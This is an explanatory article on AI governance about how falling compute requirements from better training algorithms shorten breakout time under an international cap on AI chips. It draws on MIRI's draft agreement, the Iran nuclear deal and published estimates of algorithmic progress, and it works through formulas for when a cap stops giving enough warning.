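# How algorithmic progress shortens breakout time under a cap on AI chips

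## What breakout time means under a cap on AI chips

An international agreement that forbids the most dangerous AI systems needs a way to stop people from building them in secret. Code and data are easy to hide, but the specialised chips that train large AI models are expensive, come from a handful of factories and use a lot of power, so one approach is to control the chips. A chip cap limits how many AI chips a party may hold, either in total or outside sites that inspectors monitor. The cap delays a party that breaks the agreement, because training a forbidden system on few chips takes a long time. Breakout time is the time between starting to build the forbidden system and finishing it.

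Better training methods shorten breakout time because they reach the same capability with less computation. The delay the cap provides can therefore shrink even if the cap stays where negotiators set it.

### Measuring computation and chips

Developers train an AI model by running a large amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, a little at a time. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a 3 followed by 24 zeros.

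Chips differ in speed, so a cap needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip with twice that capacity counts as two H100-equivalents.

Chips can't sustain their peak speed throughout a training run because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. The share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice is its utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic, and 8-bit numbers, which make an H100 about twice as fast. These two effects cancel out, so each chip is back at 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen H100s then perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second and need 63 million seconds, or two years, for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

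That division gives the length of one successful run. Breakout time is longer, because a project also has to gather chips and data, write and test its code, and recover from failed runs.

### Breakout time and the warning time needed

A long breakout time is useful only if it gives other parties enough time to detect a violation and respond effectively. Detection may be slow, because it depends on intelligence work, inspections or an insider who talks. Under the MIRI draft, as described in MIRI's plain-language *Summary* (2026), a suspected party then has five days to answer an inquiry. A council, at first only the United States and China, may then confirm the violation and call for sanctions. States may use cyber or military force in an emergency or once they have exhausted the alternatives. The council decides by unanimous consensus, which could be slow if one of the two countries is the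 suspect.

Suppose the others need a year for all of this. If breakout takes three years, a violator must expect to lose the project before it yields anything, and has little reason to begin. If breakout takes six months, the violator will have the system before anyone acts. The agreement then restrains the parties that keep to it but not the one it most needs to stop. Every government can make the same calculation about its rivals. Scher and colleagues warn that without mutual confidence, suspicion of covert development could bring down the whole arrangement, and a short breakout time makes that suspicion much harder to tolerate.

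The idea of breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, especially the 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, where it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before an interim deal in 2013, that time was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). The 2015 deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years, and limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for fifteen. Together these limits raised the breakout time to about twelve months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, who had served on the US National Security Council, later explained that the year was meant to leave enough time for an international response.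 American officials used this target time to structure the talks about centrifuges and uranium, and a chip cap can be negotiated in the same way.

### What a cap looks like in a draft agreement

The most detailed draft of such a cap for AI is the one by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They published it in November 2025 as an example for governments to adapt, and no state has adopted it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join. The main limits, which MIRI's summary of May 2026 leaves unchanged, are these:

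- The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval beforehand, and inspectors may monitor them.
- For models that already exist when the agreement takes force, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must go into a registered facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

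The separate limit for existing models matters for breakout because a violator could start from one of the many powerful models that developers have released for anyone to download. Training such a model further may produce a forbidden system sooner than training a new one from scratch.

The limit on clusters makes the limits on training enforceable. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach each threshold. For each size, they also give a target date, counted from the agreement's entry into force, for the authorities to have registered every such cluster.

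| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Below the top row, the values in the last two columns are close. If someone with 1,000 undeclared chips began training on the first day, they would pass 10^24 FLOP on about day 12, and the authorities aim to find the cluster by day 10. The schedule is ambitious for smaller clusters, and the draft is slightly inconsistent about it. The treaty text gives parties 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

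However, these are the times needed to reach the legal limit on training compute, which is well below the level that worries the drafters. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. About 30 models had already used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and none of them was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time to superintelligence itself, and nobody knows how much training compute that would take. Any estimate of breakout time therefore depends on an assumption about how much compute superintelligence requires, as well as on the number of chips.

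The draft also allows a shorter breakout time than it could have. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments destroyed the existing chips and closed the factories, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on monitoring to compensate for the lost time. This works only if other governments detect violations and are willing to enforce the agreement. A government could expel the inspectors and start forbidden training the same day in a declared data centre of 100,000 chips. The others would know at once and would already have the site's location, so the outcome would depend on how fast they could disable it.

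### Chips outside the inspectors' view

A secret effort is harder to deal with. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran ever went for a bomb, it would more likely use undeclared plants than the ones inspectors visited. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, calls this route a "sneak-out". The twelve-month estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants. A breakout estimate for AI has the same weakness if it counts only registered chips, and a covert project could get unregistered chips from two sources.

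Small clusters could offer one route to breakout. Under the draft, anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. A single cluster of that size is little concern because it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 63 of them hold about 1,000 chips, and would need only twelve days if they could train together without losing efficiency. The draft forbids owners to link small clusters in this way. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one task. Slow connections hamper joint training, to a degree that depends on the algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even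 fairly small data centres.

The other source is chips that should be in a registered facility but that inspectors never found. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government could also hold back part of its own stock when the register opens. Larger sites are easier to find, which limits how many chips anyone can hide in one place. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about one of 1,000, and they expect finding one below 100 to be quite difficult. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres.

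Lowering the size limit on unregistered clusters would shrink the legal stock of unregistered chips, but it would put some burden on universities and small firms. It would not reduce the number of hidden chips, which has to be estimated from intelligence. A covert project could use both legal and hidden chips at once.

### Algorithmic progress and halving time

Breakout time would not stay fixed even with a perfect count of every chip, because researchers keep finding ways to reduce required compute. Required compute is the training compute needed to reach a given capability with the algorithms available at a given date. Researchers reduce it by improving network designs, the selection of training data, and the procedures for the later stages of training. Algorithmic progress is this fall in required compute, and the halving time is how long required compute takes to fall by half.

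If a forbidden system requires 10^26 FLOP on the day the agreement takes force, a covert project with 1,000 H100-equivalents, each achieving 10^15 FLOP per second, would need 10^8 seconds to train it, or a little over three years. If algorithmic progress halves the required compute every year, a project that starts a year later with the same chips and the latest methods needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP and about 19 months. One that starts after two years needs between nine and ten months. If the other parties need a year of warning, the cap stops providing it before the agreement is two years old, even though nobody has acquired an extra chip. The one-year halving time is only for illustration; Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall each year, which halves required compute about every seven and a half months.

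Faster chips and more chips also shorten a training run, but both raise a party's total in H100-equivalents, which the cap limits. Replacing every chip with one twice as fast, for example, doubles the total. A more efficient algorithm shortens the run without changing the total. It can also pass from one group to another as a file or in a conversation, so there is no shipment for customs officers to stop.

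Two gains shorten breakout time under an unchanged cap, although they aren't algorithmic progress in the strict sense because they don't lower required compute. The first is switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the operations an H100 performs each second. The chip still counts as one H100-equivalent because the draft's formula for chip capacity multiplies speed by the length of the numbers. The second is higher utilisation, which also doesn't change the count. A team that raises utilisation from 40 to 50 percent finishes the same run in four-fifths of the time.

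Something roughly similar happened with Iran. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually stopped observing the limits and gained experience with more sophisticated centrifuges. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials later judged that even if Iran returned to its obligations, its breakout time would be less than a year because of what it had learned in the meantime.

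## Calculating breakout time when the compute needed keeps falling

Because the compute needed keeps falling, the length of a forbidden training run depends on when the violator starts. The violator may even finish sooner by waiting for better methods before starting.

### Training time at signature

Let C0 be the required compute on the day the parties sign, and R the number of FLOP per second that the violator's chips perform in practice. R is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and their utilisation. A run that starts on the day of signature takes

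T0 = C0 / R.

In an illustrative case with round numbers, the forbidden system needs 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, and the violator has 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilisation. R is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The run takes 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 95 months (nearly eight years).

Small changes in the assumptions about chips change this figure a lot. The run takes 38 months with the 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume. A negotiator should therefore use the settings that a capable violator would choose.

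The number of hidden chips matters even more. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, one reader cites the group's median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret Chinese project, before allowing for the chance of detection. That many chips would finish the run in 19 days. The 95-month case assumes that the cap works well on the day it is signed and that breakout time later falls entirely because of better algorithms.

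C0 also depends on whether the violator can build on an existing model. If it can, C0 is only the compute still needed from there. *AI breakout time*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, describes a tradeoff between which models a pause permits and how many chips it allows. A pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and allows N chips per holder might give about the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and allows 2N chips. In the formula, doubling both C0 and R leaves T0 unchanged.

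### Training time for a later start

Let h be the halving time in months. After t months the required compute has halved t/h times, so a run that starts then takes

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h).

This holds if the violator has the same chips as before and uses the best methods known on the day it starts.

Many researchers state progress as a factor per year instead of a halving time. If required compute falls by a factor of k each year, the halving time is 12 / log2(k) months, where log2(k) is the number of times required compute halves in a year. If k is 6, required compute halves 2.58 times a year, or once every 4.6 months.

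Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes this estimate alongside two similar ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a sixfold rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the sixtyfold rate, though its author expects about twentyfold over the following year.

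In the illustrative case, the main training run would take this long:

| Fall in required compute | Halving time | Start at signature | Start after 12 months | Start after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 8 months | 8 months | 95 months | 34 months | 12 months |
| Sixfold a year | 4.6 months | 95 months | 16 months | 2.6 months |
| Sixtyfold a year | 2 months | 95 months | 1.6 months | about a day |

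The cap is 10,000 chips in every cell. After two years, those chips can do what would have taken 80,000 chips at signature if required compute halves every eight months, or 360,000 if it falls sixfold a year.

### Work that doesn't shrink with the training run

A breakout time of one day is not believable, because the main run is only part of the work. Besides making its preparations and testing its methods in small experiments, a project has to train the model further after the main run, so that the model can follow instructions and carry out long tasks. If F is the time all this takes, the breakout time for a project that starts t months after signature is

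B(t) = F + T(t).

Suppose F is six months, again only for illustration. If the compute needed halves every eight months, breakout takes about 40 months when it starts after one year and 18 months when it starts after two. If the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, breakout takes 7.6 months and 6 months, nearly all of which is F. Once the main run is this short, a lower chip cap adds almost nothing to breakout time unless it also slows the experiments and the later training.

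F will probably fall too, but more slowly. Better algorithms shorten experiments and later training, which use computation, but connecting power, installing machines and finding bugs take about as long as before. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, the research group Forethought expects that even if AI systems did all the work of AI development, training each new generation could take months, although developers might speed up runs and experiments over time. If F starts at six months and halves every two years, it is still three months when the training run in the sixtyfold row has shrunk to a day.

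The time lost to breakdowns grows with the length of the training run, so it is better to count it as lower utilisation than as part of F. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of OPT, a language model from Meta. Its engineers couldn't train for more than one or two days at a stretch on 128 machines, because parts kept failing.

Negotiators should also be careful about relying on F for warning. A government can build power lines and cooling for an ordinary data centre long before it does anything forbidden, and MIRI's draft lets anyone carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. If the preparation looks innocent, the other parties may not recognise a breakout until the main run begins, which leaves them only the remaining breakout time as warning.

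### The date when the cap stops giving enough warning

Let W be the warning time needed. Ignoring F for the moment, the cap stops giving enough warning when T(t) has fallen to W. Setting T0 × 2^(−t/h) equal to W and solving for t gives the crossing date, counted in months from signature:

t* = h × log2(T0 / W).

If W is 12 months, T0 at signature is 7.9 times W, so the compute required can halve about three times before the cap stops giving a year's warning. That takes about 24 months if the requirement halves every eight months, about 14 months if it falls sixfold a year, and about six months if it falls sixtyfold a year.

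A year is a common choice for W because of the Iran deal. *AI breakout time* also uses a year as the minimum, but acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Because estimates for AI are so uncertain, it aims for a calculated breakout time of two to three years, so that the true one is at least a year. In the 95-month case with a halving time of eight months, the calculated breakout time would fall below three years after 11 months and below two years after 16.

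Adding a constant F changes the formula to h × log2(T0 / (W − F)). If F is six months, the training run has to shrink to six months instead of twelve to fit within the warning time, which takes one more halving. The crossing dates move to about 32, 18 and 8 months. If F is as long as W, the crossing never happens, and the agreement's safety depends entirely on the other parties noticing the preparatory work.

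Because t* depends on the logarithm of T0, halving the number of chips doubles T0 but delays the crossing date by only one halving time, which is eight months at the slowest of the three rates and two months at the fastest. Cutting the cap from 10,000 chips to 1,000 delays it by 27 months at the slowest rate and just under seven at the fastest. Slowing algorithmic progress helps more, since t* is proportional to h. An agreement that doubled the halving time would double the time to the crossing date.

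Barnett raises the problem that if progress continues, small unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and in the end perhaps a single consumer chip will be. The same formula can estimate when this would happen. At signature, sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored in one cluster, would need almost 5,000 years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed halves every eight months, after about eight years they could do the equivalent run in one year. They would reach that point in just under five years if progress is sixfold a year, and in about two if it is sixtyfold. Memory might hold them back for longer. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, and the parameters of the top open models already take up around 1,000, according to Barnett. Training also needs memory for much more than the parameters.

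*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates a crossing date using a warning time derived from the cost of monitoring and what each country gains by cooperating, rather than an assumed one. In Gan's model, two countries pause their AI development, one of them six months behind the other, and both keep adding chips. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly with the paused leader. By month 24, it would need only 5.74 months. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the warning time is 6.89 months, and catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that date to month 31.8.

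Catch-up time in Gan's model halves about every 23 months. At that rate, the simple formula gives a crossing date of 18 months, close to the model's own answer. But the decline in Gan's model comes from growth in chips, which a chip cap would stop. A country that froze its chips would still face the decline from algorithmic progress, which is much faster at any of the three published rates.

### Waiting before training

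We have so far taken the start date as given, but a violator can choose it, and starting at once isn't necessarily the fastest way to get the system. In the 95-month case with a halving time of eight months, a training run that starts when the agreement is signed ends almost eight years later, while a project that waits two years and then trains for one finishes three years after signing.

If the project waits s months, it finishes after

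s + T0 × 2^(−s/h) months.

Each extra month of waiting costs a month but also shortens the run. The saving is roughly the current length of the run multiplied by ln 2 / h, where ln 2 is about 0.69. At first the run is long and the saving is more than a month, so waiting pays. It stops paying when the run has shrunk to

h / ln 2, or about 1.44 halving times.

A project therefore finishes earliest if its run is that long, which is 11.5 months when the compute needed halves every eight months. A project whose run would already be shorter finishes earliest by starting immediately.

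Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, astronomers worked out when delaying a computation makes it finish sooner. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer if the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. They found that any calculation that would take more than 26 months (18 / ln 2) on a computer bought immediately would finish sooner if the researcher waited. For a 41.2-month calculation, the best plan was to wait a year, buy a faster computer and run it for 26 months, which saved 3.25 months overall.

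Sevilla and colleagues applied the argument to AI in a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI. They asked how long a developer should train to get the most computation per dollar by a fixed deadline. The answer has the same form, 1/g, where g is the yearly growth rate of whatever improves while the developer waits. If only hardware improved, runs of up to 3.6 years were justified. Adding better algorithms, based on an older estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years, reduced the limit to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets reduced it to 6.5 months.

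Under a cap measured in H100-equivalents, better algorithms are the only remaining reason to delay a training run, since bigger budgets and faster chips can't raise the limit. At the 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress, the longest training run worth doing would be about 22 months. Epoch AI later updated the analysis, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year, and found a limit of 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) for algorithms and hardware together. Leaving out hardware raises the central estimate to about 11 months.

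Commercial developers don't follow this rule closely. A defender of the model, replying to *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, concedes that companies mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The defender still expects training runs to have an upper bound of about a year while progress stays this fast. A covert project has no customers to lose, so calculating the earliest finish may suit such a project better than it suits a company.

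A covert project also has to avoid discovery, and waiting helps with this too because it shortens the training run. With a halving time of eight months, the run that finishes earliest lasts 11.5 months, already slightly less than a 12-month warning time. If the project instead waited until month 32, it would train for only six months and finish at month 38. That is two months after the earliest possible date, but the run would be exposed for about half as long. Other parties therefore can't assume that a rival will start early and give them a long run to detect.

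Waiting carries some risk, since the chips have to stay hidden and working throughout. But idle chips draw little power, and power consumption is one of the signs Scher and colleagues want investigators to look for. The project can also prepare while it waits, so the preparation time included in F may not delay the finishing date.

### Adopting better methods during the run

All this assumes that a project keeps the methods it started with. Sevilla and colleagues think this is roughly right, because developers can add better chips to a run in progress, but the training recipe may be more or less fixed at the start. A commenter on *The longest training run* disagreed, because developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model in case of a crash and can resume from one with an improved learning method.

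At the opposite extreme, a project adopts every improvement as it appears and loses nothing in the change. A month of training u months after signature then does as much as 2^(u/h) months would have done at the start. Adding up those months until they equal T0 gives the time to finish:

h × log2(1 + T0 × ln 2 / h).

A project that can do this should start at once, because it loses nothing by starting early. The table compares it with the project that waits and then trains with fixed methods, with both times counted in months from signature.

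| Fall in required compute | Best wait | Length of best run | Finish after waiting | Finish with continuous adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 8 months | 24.3 | 11.5 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| Sixfold a year | 17.8 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 18.2 |
| Sixtyfold a year | 10.2 | 2.9 | 13.1 | 10.3 |

A tighter cap delays these dates only slightly. Cutting the violator's chips by a fifth, from 10,000 to about 7,900, raises T0 from 95 months to 120. But at the eight-month halving time, the project that waits finishes after about 39 months instead of 36, and the one that adopts improvements continuously finishes after about 28 instead of 26.

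Continuous adoption also brings the crossing date forward, because the run speeds up while the other parties are still looking for it. The cap stops giving a year's warning after 17 months instead of 24 at an eight-month halving time, and after seven months instead of 14 at sixfold progress. At the sixtyfold rate, a run that starts on the day of signature takes only 10.3 months, so the cap never gives a year's warning unless F makes up the difference.

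Real projects probably fall between the two cases. Engineers can change the data or the learning settings partway through fairly easily, but a new network design often means starting again or accepting some loss. Continuous adoption is the safer assumption for the party that sets the cap because it gives the shorter breakout time for any start date. The fixed-methods formula gives an upper limit.

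### The target, the trend and the violator's access

Each of these formulas requires knowing how much compute the forbidden system needs. If it turns out to need 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, T0 is 9.5 months and the cap has already failed when it is signed. The rate at which required compute falls is also uncertain. Researchers measure it by finding newer models that match an older one with less compute, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. They can't do this for a system that nobody has built, so a breakout estimate has to use the rate measured for existing capabilities.

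The formulas also assume smooth progress, but progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut required compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A jump of that size would shorten the illustrative run from 95 months to 13 as soon as the violator learned of it. Epoch AI doubts that jumps would change its conclusions about the best length of a run. Jumps matter more for an agreement, because a single discovery between two reviews of the cap could use up most of the margin, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might come with little sign beforehand.

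Finally, algorithmic gains shorten breakout time only if they reach the violator. One participant in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that algorithms spread to covert projects while chips don't, and gives this as a reason to let chip numbers grow and hold back algorithms instead. If algorithms reach the violator after a constant delay, every crossing date moves back by the same amount, so a violator that learns of each improvement six months late reaches each crossing date six months late.

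However, a covert project may not get the full benefit of some algorithmic gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured improvement might come from better data, in which case the project would have to obtain the data as well as the idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of the improvement appears only as training runs get bigger. If so, the compute needed by a project limited to 10,000 chips would fall more slowly than the published rates.

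## Finding the rate: how algorithmic progress is measured

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers need to find models from different dates that are about equally good and know how much computation went into training each. But leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and researchers have no agreed measure of how good a model is. They have used different measures on different sets of models, and their estimates of progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

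### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

Later work usually starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues judged models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 230 of the models had all the data they needed, which was the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data.

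Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation for how loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more data (D):

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. To include algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and piece of data count for more every year. A model with one billion parameters might then do as well as an older one with two billion. They estimated the rate of this increase by fitting the equation to their data.

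Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, so the rates of progress in using each add together. If algorithmic progress doubles the value of a parameter every 24 months and the value of a piece of data every 12, it doubles the value of a unit of compute every 8 months. The doubling time estimated from real models was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The central estimate means that the compute required to reach a given level of performance fell about 2.7-fold a year.

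This interval, which the abstract rounds to 5 to 14 months, covers only the uncertainty in fitting one equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, which differed, for example, in whether progress applied to parameters, data or both. When they pooled the ten variants that best predicted models left out of the fit, the central estimate hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6. The version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference gives an interval of 2 to 22 months, probably because it also includes uncertainty about which equation is right. This interval gives a negotiator a more realistic picture of the uncertainty, but it is very wide. Halving every 2 months would cut the compute needed 64-fold each year, while halving every 22 months would cut it only 1.5-fold.

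Developers adopted better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the loss. The fitted trend implies that algorithms alone did as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but Ho and colleagues found no gain even half that large anywhere in their data. They also can't separate better algorithms from better data, since either one lets a model reach the same loss with less data.

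They tested whether progress had sped up by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. The difference was large only when that year was 2017, when the transformer appeared. For other years, progress was usually only slightly faster after the split, and they had too little data to rule out a modest acceleration.

The more serious limitation today is that the data stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Since then, developers have gained a great deal from the training that follows pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An estimate based on pretraining loss includes none of these gains.

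### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks, the tests that researchers use to compare models, do capture later training. But each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got around this by combining 38 benchmarks. They gave each of 179 models a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, choosing the numbers that best fit 1,324 scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Researchers can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

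To turn capability into a rate of algorithmic progress, they used the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. The constant k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute alone. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and the group had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so required compute fell about sixfold a year.

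This approach separates the effects of algorithms and scale better, because only scale changes within a family. But k is estimated from just twelve models, four in each family, and the resulting rate is very sensitive to it. The rate is about fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 and about twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. A lower k means extra compute explains less of the improvement, so the equation attributes more of it to algorithms. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out, and their full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

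They also calculated the rate for the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, and got about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The most capable model is not always the most efficiently trained, because a rich developer can make up for mediocre methods by using more chips.

Benchmark scores can also mislead, because a model may do better by using more computation on each answer, which doesn't count as training. Using a single value of k assumes that algorithmic gains are equally large at every scale. If they aren't, the estimated rate may be wrong for a covert project with few chips.

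### Catching up with a capability someone has already reached

A breakout estimate depends on whether the violator is trying to build something new or copy something that exists. Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, separates these cases in MIRI's study of models from 2023 to 2025. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability already reached. Frontier progress is the gain in efficiency of the best methods at the largest scale in use.

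Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress, because researchers can check which models reached a given score and how much compute each one took. Measuring frontier progress since 2012 exactly would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's compute. Nobody has done this, so researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

Catch-up should be faster because once a strong model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. They also know that the capability is possible, and they may have learned how the first developer achieved it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models because their compute figures don't include the compute used for the original model. Scher's method counts any compute a follower saves in these ways.

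Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate for that level. The median rate was a 16-fold fall in compute a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which is where the sixtyfold figure comes from.

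The median is a better guide than the weighted average, because two extreme levels raise the average. At six of the nine levels that received any weight, compute fell between 9-fold and 26-fold a year. At level 45 the rate was almost 30,000-fold, but that figure extrapolates a short burst of progress to a full year, using six models released within seven months of 2025. Removing that level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, and also removing level 25, where the rate was 210-fold, lowers it to about 17-fold.

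A critic in the comments had a more specific explanation. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and Grok 3 from xAI, are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next ones to reach it look like a huge improvement in efficiency. The critic proposed separate rates for catching up with such developers and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

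Scher replied that neither model explained the result. Llama 3.1 wasn't the most influential model at its own level. Grok 3 mattered more, but without it the compute at level 45 still fell more than 3,000-fold a year. Levels 30, 35 and 40 included neither model and still showed 16- to 26-fold progress. When Scher reran the analysis with both models removed, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

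The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still thought it significant that removing a couple of models could move the average so much. That does seem significant, and it is another reason to prefer the median. The critic also agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

Other objections are harder to settle. Newer developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, or the questions may leak into the training data. Either would make a model look more capable than it is. Reasoning models need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute when answering, and a violator also needs chips to run the finished system. The missing compute figures for closed models could bias the rate in either direction. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, in which case including it would make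 the fall at that level less steep. But the critic expected that leaving out closed models would usually understate progress.

Scher expected a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold in MIRI's summary of the study, and doesn't treat the 16-fold or 60-fold figures as forecasts. The critic's forecast concerned DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and was the most efficient model at its level in September 2025. The critic predicted that a year later somebody would match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13-fold less, and Scher thought this quite likely. The two were therefore close on the number that matters for catch-up, despite their long argument about methods.

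### Falling prices and retraining old models

The falling price of using AI models is another source of evidence. Gundlach and colleagues used it in *Price of Progress* (2025) to infer that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. As quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, they looked only at open models, to reduce distortion from changes in competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

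However, a price reflects the cost of running a model, while a chip cap delays training. Running cost depends mostly on the number of parameters, and training compute depends on that number multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the data uses the same training compute but gets a model that costs about half as much to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Prices could therefore fall quickly while the compute required for training hardly changed.

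Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, which implies a halving time of six months. The price study implies seven and a half months and the 2024 baseline about eight. The agreement among these figures is weak evidence about how fast required compute is falling now, because Amodei's is a guess about the whole field, the price study concerns the cost of use, and the 2024 baseline concerns pretraining loss up to 2023.

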